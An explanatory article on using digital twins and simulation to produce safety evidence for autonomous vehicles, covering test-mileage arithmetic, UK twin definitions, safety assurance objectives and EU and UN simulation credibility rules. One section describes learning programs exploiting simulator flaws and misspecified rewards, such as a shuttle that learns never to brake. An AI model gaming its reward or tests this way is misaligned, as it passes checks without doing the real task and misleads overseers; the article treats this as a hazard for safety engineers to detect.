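# Digital twins for testing safety-critical autonomous systems

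## What a digital twin is and why autonomous systems are tested in one

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular object, process or place that engineers keep up to date with data. They use twins to monitor machines, plan maintenance and try out changes before making them. The practice is older than the term. *Maturity of Vehicle Digital Twins* (Klar, Arvidsson and Angelakis, 2024) traces it to the Apollo programme, for which NASA built at least two identical spacecraft so that staff on Earth could reproduce the conditions of the craft in space and support decisions during the mission.

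Digital twins now also provide safety evidence for autonomous cars, drones and mobile robots. Developers and regulators want to know before release how often such a machine will cause serious harm, and they cannot find this out from field trials alone.

### The limits of test driving

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They began with the easiest case, a fleet that never kills anyone, and asked how many miles it would have to drive to show that its true death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

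Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. A vehicle with that failure rate gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n. Once this probability is down to 5%, a clean record over n miles would be a remarkable stroke of luck for so dangerous a vehicle, and the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F. Setting (1 − F)^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − F). For a very small F, the term ln(1 − F) is practically equal to −F, which leaves:

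miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. Dividing this by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives roughly 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and a larger fleet would finish sooner but still have to cover the same total distance.

This is a lower bound, because real fleets will have fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Test driving can therefore establish very little about deaths, but it can establish a good deal about ordinary crashes, because 3.9 million miles without an injury,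 or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to show that a fleet matches the reported human rates.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. No developer starts out knowing so little, and the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The contributor still defends such calculations as a check on optimistic claims, because they assume the best possible conditions for the claimant, in which nothing relevant changes.

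Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a systematic mapping of 235 studies, that a software change can require new evidence. At the pace assumed above, 100 cars cover about 1.8 million miles in a month, less than 1% of the 275 million. A developer that releases new software every month would never finish if each release reset the mileage to zero. How many of the old miles still count depends on what the update changed, and the developer has to justify that separately.

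Road trials also miss many dangerous situations. Wright, Khatry and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory note in *Twins, pyramids and environments* that many of the situations most likely to end in an accident rarely occur in typical driving. Staging them deliberately could kill someone. In a simulation, testers can run a thousand slight variations of such a situation in parallel. Kalra and Paddock list virtual testing among the methods developers will need, though they expect uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

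### The UK Government's definition

Whether such a simulation counts as a "digital twin" depends on the definition. *Digital Twin (official)*, guidance that the UK Government published on 29 October 2025, gives a demanding one. The guidance covers twins for use in testing and in safety cases. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

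Under this definition, a twin must mimic its real counterpart to a known tolerance and without statistical bias. The tolerance is the largest difference between twin and reality that users accept for a stated purpose, and bias is systematic error in one direction. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop. A twin whose predictions scatter evenly between 38 and 42 metres is imprecise but unbiased. A twin that predicts 38 metres every time is more consistent but worse for safety work, because it always makes the car seem safer than it is. For complex twins, the guidance requires only that the true value lie within a stated percentile of the predictions. This permits wide uncertainty but no substantial over- or underestimate.

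Every twin has two written limits, a validation envelope and an assumption set. The validation envelope is the range of conditions within which someone has shown that the twin matches reality. For example, if a twin is based on measurements from a certain range of temperatures, users can trust it within that range, but at some point outside it the physics changes and the twin stops being valid. The assumption set lists what the twin represents and what it leaves out. According to the guidance, for example, the twin of a car's brake system need not model the effects of a collision with another car, as long as the assumption set records the omission.

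A twin also represents one known physical entity. A manufacturer may keep a template for a type of car, but each car it builds has its own twin. Data must be able to flow both ways, usually with sensor readings going into the twin and decisions or predictions coming out. The real machine must stay safe if this connection fails, so the twin may advise a control system, but the system must not depend on it. The twin must also run fast enough for the decisions that rely on it. For an aircraft engine, updating the twin after each landing can be enough.

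The connection need not be permanent. The guidance distinguishes three states:

- **Connected:** the twin currently receives data from its real counterpart.
- **Semi-connected:** the twin runs on simulated data but keeps at least one real data feed, for instance the actual air temperature combined with invented vibrations.
- **Disconnected:** the twin matched its counterpart up to the moment of separation and now runs on simulated data only.

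Hazardous tests call for the disconnected state, so that the twin can crash without damaging the car. A disconnected twin still counts as a twin if its users record its state, but it can return to the connected state only while it still mimics its counterpart accurately. For example, a twin copied from a car in spring is less accurate in autumn, after the car's brake pads have worn down.

The guidance describes integrating component twins into a twin of a whole platform (the complete machine, such as a car or a drone) as a significant challenge but proven in industry. It calls twins of infrastructure and other environments "currently unproven technology". This matters for autonomous driving because a useful test needs models of both the street and the car.

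### Models, shadows and the looser usage

An older classification is based only on how data flows. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature on factories into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the scheme with cars. A design drawing on a computer is a digital model, because no data passes automatically between it and any real car. A dashboard display of speed and mileage is a digital shadow, because data from the car updates it automatically but it cannot change the car. A digital object is a digital twin only if data also flows back automatically, so that a change in the digital object changes the real one.

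The two definitions can classify the same software differently. A crude model with an automatic data link in both directions is a twin under the older scheme, however badly it predicts, but the UK definition excludes it because it has no known tolerance. An accurate twin that testers have disconnected for a crash test is still a twin under the UK definition, even though no data is flowing. The UK criteria are more useful for safety evidence because the direction of a data link does not show whether a simulated car brakes like the real one.

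Much driving research meets neither definition. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues observe in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) that researchers often use "digital twin" for virtual replicas of driving environments in general. According to *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023), these usually include a sensor model, a three-dimensional map and a traffic flow model, none of which has to correspond to a particular vehicle. The review of earlier digital twin work in *Mind the Gap!* (2021) includes an experiment that used the video game GTA5 to test object recognition.

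*Two is Better Than One* (2023) offers a more careful example. It uses the simulator for the Donkey Car, an open-source radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale, as its digital twin. It relies on an earlier comparison in which three lane-keeping programs produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car. This is evidence that the simulator resembles the car, but it concerns only one aspect of the behaviour of a type of car, not an individual vehicle. It also comes from a finished experiment rather than a continuing exchange of data.

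The looser usage has practical reasons. Researchers who want to compare driving programs need a simulator that many groups can share, and a live link to one vehicle would add cost without improving the comparison. Where a link exists, it often runs one way. Klar and colleagues graded published vehicle twins on a six-level scale and found that most had reached the third level, real-time monitoring, while two-way exchange begins at the fourth. *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024) also notes that what authors call a digital twin is often a digital shadow.

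Practitioners want more than this. *A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins* (Pfeiffer, Neumann et al., 2026) received 96 responses, 43 of them complete, from members of a German research project on software-defined cars. Participants rated a two-way connection as a very important property of a digital twin and validation of the vehicle as a very important purpose. These ratings describe what a twin should be. Pfeiffer and colleagues assumed that actual twins were still uncommon in the industry, and they found no common understanding of the term there.

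### One simulated test, step by step

Driving simulations test vehicles in much the same way, whatever they are called. The system under test is the software, hardware or whole platform whose behaviour the testers want to examine. It could be a car's driving software, for example.

1. The testers load a scenario, which is a description of a situation over time: the place, the conditions, the other actors and what they do. In this case a car travels at 50 km/h along a wet street, and a pedestrian steps onto a crossing from behind a parked van.
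2. Sensor models compute what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would register from its current position.
3. The driving software processes this data as it would process real sensor data. It identifies objects, estimates the car's own position, plans a path and issues commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.
4. A vehicle model calculates how the car moves in response, given its weight, its tyres and the wet surface. The simulator also moves the pedestrian and any other actors.
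5. The sensor models compute new data from the new positions, and the cycle continues from step 3 until the scenario is over.
6. A scoring program compares the recorded run with the requirement, for instance that the car must stop at least one metre short of the pedestrian, and returns a pass or a fail.

Everything in this list except the driving software belongs to the test environment, including the scoring program, and an error in any part of that environment can change the test result. Wright and colleagues conclude that a virtual environment must include anything that could affect the result of the same test in the real world. This quickly makes the simulation complicated. For example, rain may scatter the lidar signal, and if the car has radar, the modellers may have to specify how strongly each significant object reflects radio waves.

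Step 5 makes this a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions determine what it senses next. Feeding the software a fixed recording is cheaper, but if the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded images don't change in response. In the literature that Lambertenghi and colleagues review, the two methods sometimes give different results about which inputs cause a failure.

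### Which parts are real

Testers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. The table below lists the names of the common arrangements, following the definitions of Lambertenghi and colleagues.

| Configuration | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is still a computational model | Driving logic, vehicle and surroundings |
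| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The environment with which the software interacts |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the electronic control unit (an on-board computer) | The inputs to that hardware, or its environment |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete physical vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings |

A project typically moves down the table as the product develops. Each row includes effects that the rows above can only approximate, such as the delays of a real computer or the response of real brakes, but each test costs more.

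The names are less informative than they look, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record whether each of six components is real or simulated: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localisation (the estimate of the vehicle's own position), actuation (steering, brakes and the resulting motion) and the control computer with its software. For example, two projects in their review, Sim-on-Wheels and AD-VILS, both put a physical vehicle in the loop and surround it with virtual traffic, but Sim-on-Wheels includes the vehicle's real sensors in the test, while AD-VILS simulates the perception inputs. A fault in how the camera handles low sun could therefore show up in Sim-on-Wheels but would stay hidden in AD-VILS.

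Using physical equipment does not guarantee that a test is relevant either. A model car in a laboratory has real motors and a real camera, but it may not show how a two-tonne vehicle would behave.

### When the simulation and the road disagree

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one. It can mislead testers in two directions, as the car on the wet street illustrates. The car's braking distance is roughly its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. If the real car decelerates at 6 metres per second squared on this surface, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

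If the simulated tyres grip too well and the model car decelerates at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres. It passes a scenario with 14 metres of room, although the real car would hit the pedestrian. Passing a test in simulation that the real system would fail creates false confidence. If the simulated road is too slippery and the model car decelerates at 5 m/s², it needs 19 metres to stop. The test then gives a false alarm in a scenario with 18 metres of room, because the model car fails where the real car would have stopped in time.

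False confidence is the more dangerous error, because nobody looks for a fault that a test has apparently ruled out. False alarms also waste engineers' time on defects of the simulator and may lead them to make a sound system worse so that it passes the simulated test. The example also shows why a tolerance makes sense only for a stated use. An error of four metres in the braking distance is decisive here but would hardly matter in a test of whether the car picks the correct lane for a left turn.

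Two kinds of check are therefore necessary. Verification checks that the system under test meets its stated requirements, such as the one-metre margin in the example. Validation of the twin checks, against measurements, that the twin behaves enough like the real thing for its intended use. Simulation engineers, including Wright and colleagues, also use "verification" for checking that a model's equations are implemented and solved correctly. If nobody has validated the twin, a verification result obtained in it is evidence only about the twin.

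Validation also has to cover the right conditions. A platform's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to operate, such as types of road, weather, speeds, or, for a drone, airspace. The twin's validation envelope may not match this domain. For example, if a shuttle bus is meant to run in snow but all the measurements behind its twin come from dry summer days, a simulated test in snow is inside the domain but outside the envelope. The test may still be useful for finding faults, but passing it is weak evidence of safety.

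Researchers have put much more work into narrowing the reality gap than into finding out when it changes a test result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined, 76% propose ways to reduce the gap. Only 61 studies report measurements in more than one of four categories (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). A study can therefore make simulated camera images look more like real ones without showing that the car would pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road. Only a small share of studies in this literature directly compare simulated failures with physical ones.

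### Three questions for each case

Evidence from a digital twin can fail at several points, and the cases in the following sections guard against failure at different ones. Three questions apply to every case.

1. **Is the test environment good enough for the conclusion that people draw from it?** The manufacturer usually builds the models, while a regulator has to accept the results and, as Wright and colleagues note, is unlikely to have the capacity to examine every model itself. The answer therefore depends on what the manufacturer can show about tolerance, validation envelope and assumption set, and vehicle approval rules have begun to specify this.
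2. **How do the testers check the platform's behaviour in it?** Someone has to turn a safety requirement into scenarios and into a precise rule for pass and fail. An accurate twin is of little help if the scenarios omit the dangerous situation or the scoring program measures the wrong thing.
3. **What prevents anyone from changing the tested system without permission afterwards?** A test result applies to the version that the testers ran. An attacker, an insider or a hurried release that skips its checks can put a different version on the road, and the evidence then describes a machine that is no longer in use.

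## What the UK safety guidance asks of a test environment

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* is a British guide to the evidence that a safety case for an autonomous system should contain. It comes from the Safety Critical Systems Club's Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), whose members come from industry, government agencies and universities. The club is a professional network, not a regulator, and the guide has no legal force.

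The first edition, by Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues (2019), covered only individual computations, such as a program that finds pedestrians in camera images. Alexander, Asgari and colleagues (2020) extended the guide to complete machines. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) revised it after users had applied it to several projects. A fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2024), appeared in February 2024. The objectives below use the numbering and wording of the 2022 edition (SCSC-153B).

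That edition contains 44 objectives at three levels:

- **Computation (19 objectives):** the software and hardware that turn an input into an output, for example a route planner. The work at this level mostly aims to prevent faults.
- **Autonomy architecture (11 objectives):** the way computations fit into the machine, including safeguards such as a check on the health of the sensors or on whether a planned route makes sense. Here the aim is to tolerate faults.
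- **Platform (14 objectives):** what the complete machine should and should not do, and what effects it may have on its surroundings.

Each objective is a one-sentence outcome, followed by a discussion and some examples of how developers might achieve it. Developers may choose other methods, but the working group expects them to provide evidence that they have met the objective.

### Objective COM2-6

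Objective COM2-6 is "The test environment is appropriate." The Safety Critical Systems Club briefly explains that test results become part of the assurance case, so anyone who relies on them needs confidence in the environment that produced them. This environment includes physical assets, software code and test cases.

An error in any of these can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a shuttle bus must stop at least one metre short of a pedestrian. A shuttle that stops too close could still pass because the distance sensor at the test track reads half a metre too long, which is a fault in a physical asset, or because the scoring program measures from the front axle instead of the bumper, which is a fault in the code. It could also pass because the test cases include only adults who cross in daylight and leave out the conditions in which it fails.

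The working group also expects developers to keep the test environment under configuration management, which means recording which version of each item they used and controlling who may change it. Otherwise, an engineer could lower the required distance to half a metre or delete a difficult scenario, and the next test report would show an improvement that had nothing to do with the shuttle. Configuration management makes results comparable and repeatable, but it can't make them correct, since a simulator with the wrong tyre friction will give the same wrong results every time.

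For this reason, the objective also calls for validation. A test environment will probably represent some part of the real world, such as the vehicle that will carry the algorithm or the process that generated its training data, and developers have to validate that representation. The working group refers them to standard methods of simulation validation, possibly combined with a standard set of scenarios like the one aviation specialists use to test flight simulators. It warns elsewhere that aviation is well understood and that choosing such a set will be harder in many other domains. The objective sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality, which is covered in more detail by vehicle approval rules.

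An appendix shows how the effort might vary with the importance of the computation. For COM2-6, it proposes these activities:

| Activity | Basic | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Protect it against unintentional changes | Yes | Yes |
| Validate it | No | Yes |
| Put it under configuration control | No | Yes |
| Protect it against unauthorised changes | No | Yes |

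"Basic" is for computations of very low criticality, for example because a highly reliable subsystem monitors them. The Safety Critical Systems Club has less confidence in this appendix than in the objectives themselves, and the table is hard to reconcile with the main text, which calls for validation without making an exception for minor computations. Leaving out validation is defensible only if something else will catch the failures that an inaccurate simulation hides. If a separate emergency brake is supposed to catch them, its own tests need a validated environment.

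### Learning programs that exploit the simulator

Validation is especially important when a program has learned its behaviour in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This process does not distinguish features of the environment that exist in reality from those that don't. If a flaw in the simulator makes reward easy to earn, the program may learn to exploit the flaw instead of learning to drive.

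For example, suppose simulated pedestrians always jump back when a vehicle comes within two metres. A shuttle trained in this simulator earns reward for punctuality and loses it for collisions. It may learn that it never has to brake for pedestrians, because they always get out of the way. If the developers test it in the same simulator, it will complete every run on time and without a collision. On a real street, it could hit a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and doesn't move out of the way.

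The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that developers might protect themselves by training a system in one synthetic environment and evaluating it in another, just as an image classifier is usually tested on pictures it has not seen in training. In the example, a second simulator with less agile pedestrians would expose the problem immediately.

The protection depends on the two simulators having different flaws. If both use the same commercial pedestrian model, the shuttle will pass in both. Separate simulators are also expensive to develop and maintain, and the working group expects their results to be difficult to compare. If the shuttle passes in one and fails in the other, somebody has to find out which simulator is closer to reality, which requires real-world measurements. The group's alternative is to make the learned behaviour explainable, so that engineers could see that the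 shuttle relies on pedestrians jumping back. This may require a different method for each task.

A second simulator is less helpful if the reward is wrong. The working group distinguishes between an environment that responds incorrectly and a reward that does not match what the designers want. If the designers penalise collisions but forget near misses, the shuttle may learn to pass within ten centimetres of pedestrians even in a perfectly accurate simulator. An evaluation that uses the same scoring rule will not reveal this in any simulator.

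### Safe behaviour of the complete platform

COM2-6 belongs to the computation level, but the same concern applies when developers test a whole vehicle. They first need to know what the vehicle is supposed to do, and objective PLT1-2 requires a definition of acceptably safe behaviour for the particular platform in its intended operational domain.

The Safety Critical Systems Club advises developers to begin with outcomes, such as "the vehicle stops too late", instead of component failures, such as "the brakes are applied too late". A vehicle can stop too late even though every component works as designed, for instance because nobody expected a pedestrian to appear there. An outcome's severity depends on the situation, so developers have to identify the situations in which it would be dangerous and give reasons to believe their list is complete.

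They also need to define a safe state that the platform can stay in for a long time, and a way to reach it. For a car this might be standing still, but a stationary car is not safe in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. The definition should also cover what happens if the vehicle leaves its intended domain.

Under objective PLT1-5, developers verify that the platform meets these requirements and keep records they can show a regulator. The working group recommends a gradual approach that begins with simulation and real tests in controlled places, such as closed roads. Simulation is particularly valuable for testing faults, because a simulated brake failure harms nobody. However, the group warns that it may be difficult to show that the simulation represents reality well enough. It adds that there are many examples of autonomy techniques exploiting flaws in simulations, and cites a 2018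 study of programs that played Atari video games.

The number of tests is a poor measure of how much of the domain they cover. A thousand runs on a straight, dry road leave most of a city untested. The working group mentions a scheme that sorts test conditions into four categories: the operational design domain, object and event detection and response, manoeuvres, and fault management. Developers can use such a scheme to find gaps, for example if they have tested left turns and sensor failures but never a sensor failure during a left turn.

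Objective PLT1-6 extends the work into operation, when developers monitor the platform and its surroundings for new hazards, including cyber threats. A vehicle that leaves its intended domain has to respond at once by returning to it or reaching a safe state. If vehicles leave the domain routinely, developers have to make a more fundamental change, possibly to the assumptions behind their tests. A large fleet may drive too many miles for developers to analyse all the data it records, so the group also expects them to have a rationale for which data they examine.

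These objectives refer to simulations and synthetic environments and do not use the term "digital twin", but one suggestion for managing fleets comes close to the idea. Developers could collect information from individual vehicles, reproduce their behaviour in a synthetic environment and compare them in standard scenarios. The Safety Critical Systems Club again makes this conditional on first showing that the environment is suitably representative.

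### An assurance case for a shuttle in the rain

An invented example shows how the objectives work together. An operator wants to run a driverless shuttle bus on a fixed route and claims that it stops for pedestrians in rain. Nobody can test this claim until the operator specifies the shuttle's speed, how heavy the rain is and how much distance the shuttle has to stop. A testable version might be: "At up to 20 km/h and in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, the shuttle stops at least one metre short of any pedestrian who steps onto a crossing ten metres or more ahead."

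At 20 km/h, the shuttle covers 5.6 metres per second. If it needs half a second to detect the pedestrian and start braking, it travels 2.8 metres in that time. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle to protect standing passengers, takes another 5.1 metres. The shuttle therefore stops after 7.9 metres, 2.1 metres short of the pedestrian. If the twin's tolerance for the stopping distance is half a metre, testers need a gap of 1.5 metres in simulation to be sure of one metre on the road.

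The operator does not have to invent the structure of the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, provide templates for systems with machine-learning components. In a much simplified form, the case for the shuttle could look like this:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers the dangerous situations on the route | Hazard analysis and a survey of every crossing | At one bus stop, people often step out only five metres ahead |
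| The shuttle detects pedestrians in rain | Labelled recordings from the route, with and without pedestrians | No recording shows heavy rain after dark |
| The brakes are strong enough on a wet road | Track measurements with an empty and a full shuttle | The testers used new tyres |
| The twin behaves like the shuttle | Comparison of simulated runs with track runs in rain | It only drizzled during the track runs, so heavy rain is outside the validation envelope |
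| The shuttle meets the requirement in the twin | 3,000 varied simulated runs without a failure | The scoring program measures from the front axle |
| The shuttle in service is the one that the testers examined | Version records for software and sensors | A supplier has since replaced the camera |

The last row depends on the guide's objectives for adaptation, ARC3-1 and ARC3-2, which deal with changes after release.

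By the formula for a clean driving record, the 3,000 simulated runs in the table support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 1,000 would fail. This applies only to the mix of scenarios that the testers chose. Even at that rate, a shuttle that meets ten such pedestrians on a rainy day could fail once in a hundred rainy days. The operator can easily add another 300,000 runs, but they would not resolve the doubt in the row above, because if the twin makes heavy rain too transparent, it does so in every run.

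Now suppose the operator returns to the track in heavy rain and finds that the shuttle takes 0.4 seconds longer to detect a pedestrian. It then needs 10.1 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so it hits a pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead. The claim is false, and the operator has to change the shuttle or the claim. If the shuttle slows to 15 km/h in heavy rain, it stops in 6.6 metres despite the delay. The operator could instead restrict the claim to light rain. The shuttle would then have to recognise heavy rain and reach a safe state, and the operator would need evidence that it can do both.

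### What SACE and AMLAS add

The University of York has produced two related guides. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) covers the machine-learning component, and SACE covers the complete autonomous system in a complex environment.

The Safety Critical Systems Club compared its objectives with the first version of AMLAS, published in February 2021. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, from the scope of the safety case to the deployment of the model, and provides a pattern for the safety argument at each stage. The club's guide describes the evidence but leaves the form of the argument to the user. A developer who follows AMLAS must also write down the assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties behind the safety requirements and the data. In the shuttle example, this would make it harder to overlook that no recording shows heavy rain after dark.

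AMLAS also treats verifying the model and deploying it as separate stages, each with its own argument. A pedestrian detector that performs well on stored images still has to work inside the shuttle, with the shuttle's camera and computer. AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning that ends before release, so the club's advice on separate environments is more directly relevant to a program that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

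The University of York's SACE is worded more strictly, with "shall" for every required element. It is written for reviewers and safety assessors as well as engineers, so that they know which criteria to use when judging whether the work is sufficient. It describes SCSC-153B as complementary guidance, so a developer can use the York guides to structure the argument and the club's guide as a checklist of topics.

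York's broader Body of Knowledge on assuring autonomy has a separate entry for the use of simulation. The Safety Critical Systems Club sees an advantage in this and concedes that its own guide may dilute the topic by spreading it over several objectives. It defends its approach by arguing that simulating a single computation raises different problems from simulating a whole platform.

### Who decides what is appropriate?

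COM2-6 does not define "appropriate", so a developer could call a poor simulator appropriate and claim to have met the objective. Two developers could also accept very different errors in the same kind of test without contradicting the guide.

The working group anticipated this objection and explained that it used words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that the guide could apply to many kinds of system, and that users must describe and justify their interpretations. The Safety Critical Systems Club kept this explanation in the 2024 edition. Under the 2022 edition, developers of important systems should also list plausible techniques that they did not use and give their reasons, which must be very strong if the system is highly critical. Independent reviewers can then judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

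Requiring a justification instead of a fixed number is reasonable, because the right tolerance depends on the use, and the guide covers systems as different as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis programs. A written justification also gives a reviewer something specific to reject. If the shuttle's operator writes that the twin is appropriate because it matched the track runs, the reviewer can ask how hard it was raining during those runs.

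The answer is weaker if there is no competent reviewer, or if reviewers do not know what a good justification looks like. The Safety Critical Systems Club admits in its list of known issues that it is often unclear how best to satisfy an objective and how to demonstrate this. It says that more detailed advice will require more practical experience. Until then, the quality of a justification depends heavily on the people who write and review it.

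In 2022, the club did not yet consider the guide's objectives "proven through use" and acknowledged that they rested more on theory than on practice. Projects that had applied the previous edition led the club to clarify the wording of PLT1-2 and delete PLT1-3, which had become unnecessary. These corrections are useful, but they do not show that systems developed with the guide are safer.

Two years later, the Safety Critical Systems Club moved its comparisons with other guidance into a separate document, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), and stopped maintaining them, explaining that confidence in the guide's content was now established. The comparisons only partly support this confidence, because they show whether the guide covers the same topics as other guides, but not whether a developer who works through all the topics will notice that a simulator models rain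 incorrectly.

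## How vehicle approval rules judge a simulation

A vehicle regulator has to grant or refuse approval, so it needs a more definite answer than "appropriate". In the European Union, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new type of vehicle applies to a national type-approval authority. The authority examines documents and sample vehicles, usually with the help of a technical service (a testing organisation), and its approval covers all vehicles of that type. If some of the evidence for an automated vehicle comes from simulation, the authority must decide whether to accept it.

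An approval authority judges a simulation through a credibility assessment, which examines the simulation and the people who run it. If the result is favourable, the authority can rely on simulated tests under stated conditions, though the vehicle may still fail those tests.

The rules do not set a single maximum error for all simulations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, explains in its guidance on the EU rules that manufacturers can build virtual tests in too many ways for general thresholds to be meaningful. It also considers comparing a simulation with real measurements insufficient on its own, because such comparisons cover few conditions and real-world data are hard to obtain. The assessment therefore also covers how the manufacturer built, checked and managed the simulation.

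### The rules in October 2026

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the credibility assessment in Part 4 of Annex III. The regulation covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or between two fixed points. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. The original scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. The European Commission has begun to lift this limit, starting with valet parking, so an error in a parking simulation could affect many more cars.

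The United Nations began with guidelines, including the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM). According to *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025), NATM's main requirement for simulation is that manufacturers provide evidence that their virtual toolchains are credible. Under NATM, virtual tests can complement track and real-road tests once the virtual tool has been assessed. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024) lists a July 2024 proposal to turn later UN guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing.

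Two UN texts followed. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes it as a framework its signatories can use to regulate and validate automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum voted for the new rules on 24 June 2026.

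The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it could be adopted is about the end of January 2027.

The UN drafts leave more to the manufacturer's own argument than traditional vehicle regulations do. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers will have to show that their track and road tests are credible too. Guidance on interpreting the two texts was still in draft when UNECE's *Proposal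 for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) went to a working party for its September session.

Great Britain is setting up its own authorisation scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act leaves the technical requirements to secondary legislation and contains no test for the credibility of a simulation. In June 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

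### What the simulation is supposed to show

In a hypothetical example of the EU assessment, a manufacturer has built a driverless delivery van for use in one town. It wants to use a digital twin of the van as evidence that the van stops in time for obstacles at speeds of up to 50 km/h.

The European Commission requires the manufacturer to describe the complete toolchain, the objective of the tests and how the results support the wider validation of the van. The manufacturer must also list its modelling assumptions, the resulting limitations and the sources of uncertainty. It chooses the tolerance itself but must justify that choice for the test objective.

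The depth of the assessment depends on the harm that an error could cause and on how much the simulated results influence the automated driving system. Some models need the full assessment, some need none, and for those in between the assessor decides. The Joint Research Centre suggests four levels of use, adapted from guidance on simulation for rotorcraft certification:

| Level | Role of the simulation in the approval | Example for the van |
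|---|---|---|
| De-risking | It helps engineers prepare and earns no credit | Engineers try out a braking strategy in the twin |
| Critical point analysis | It helps them explore behaviour and cover selected critical points | The twin shows which obstacle positions are hardest |
| Partial credit | It covers part of the test domain, and physical tests supplement it | The twin covers speeds between those driven on the track |
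| Full credit | It replaces physical approval tests | Nobody repeats the simulated stops on a track |

The European Commission does not allow even a simulation with full credit to replace the physical tests in Part 3 of the same annex. These include tests with a vehicle that cuts in, or with an obstacle that becomes visible only when the vehicle ahead swerves. The Commission accepts simulation as additional evidence, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic.

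### Versions, data and staff

The EU rules also require configuration management. The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for the approval and be able to trace each result to its version.

The Joint Research Centre offers optional tables, many of them taken from NASA, for scoring this and most other steps from 0 to 4. A nearly identical new release of a simulation scores 4 for its structure, while a new model or a major change scores 1. A manufacturer that replaces the van's tyre model therefore loses some of the confidence built up in the old one, even if the new one is better.

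The manufacturer also documents the data behind the models and how it calibrated them. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its results agree with measurements. If the engineers adjust the tyre grip to match ten track stops and then present the same ten stops as validation, the agreement shows only that the adjustment worked. The documents should let an assessor notice this reuse. A twin also can't be more accurate than the data behind it, so if the track equipment measures stopping distances to within 0.3 metres, the manufacturer can't claim that its twin is accurate to 0.1 metres.

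Many simulations contain random elements, such as when a pedestrian steps out. The manufacturer must state how much the results of these simulations vary and make every run exactly repeatable. An assessor can then replay, for example, the only run in 1,000 in which the vehicle hit someone.

The assessment covers staff competence because a sound model can still give misleading results if someone uses it incorrectly. An analyst who does not know that the twin is based on dry roads may set the friction to that of ice, and the software will return a stopping distance without any warning. The European Commission requires evidence that the people who validate the toolchain and those who use it are competent. The manufacturer can provide this by showing how it applies ISO 9001 or a similar quality standard.

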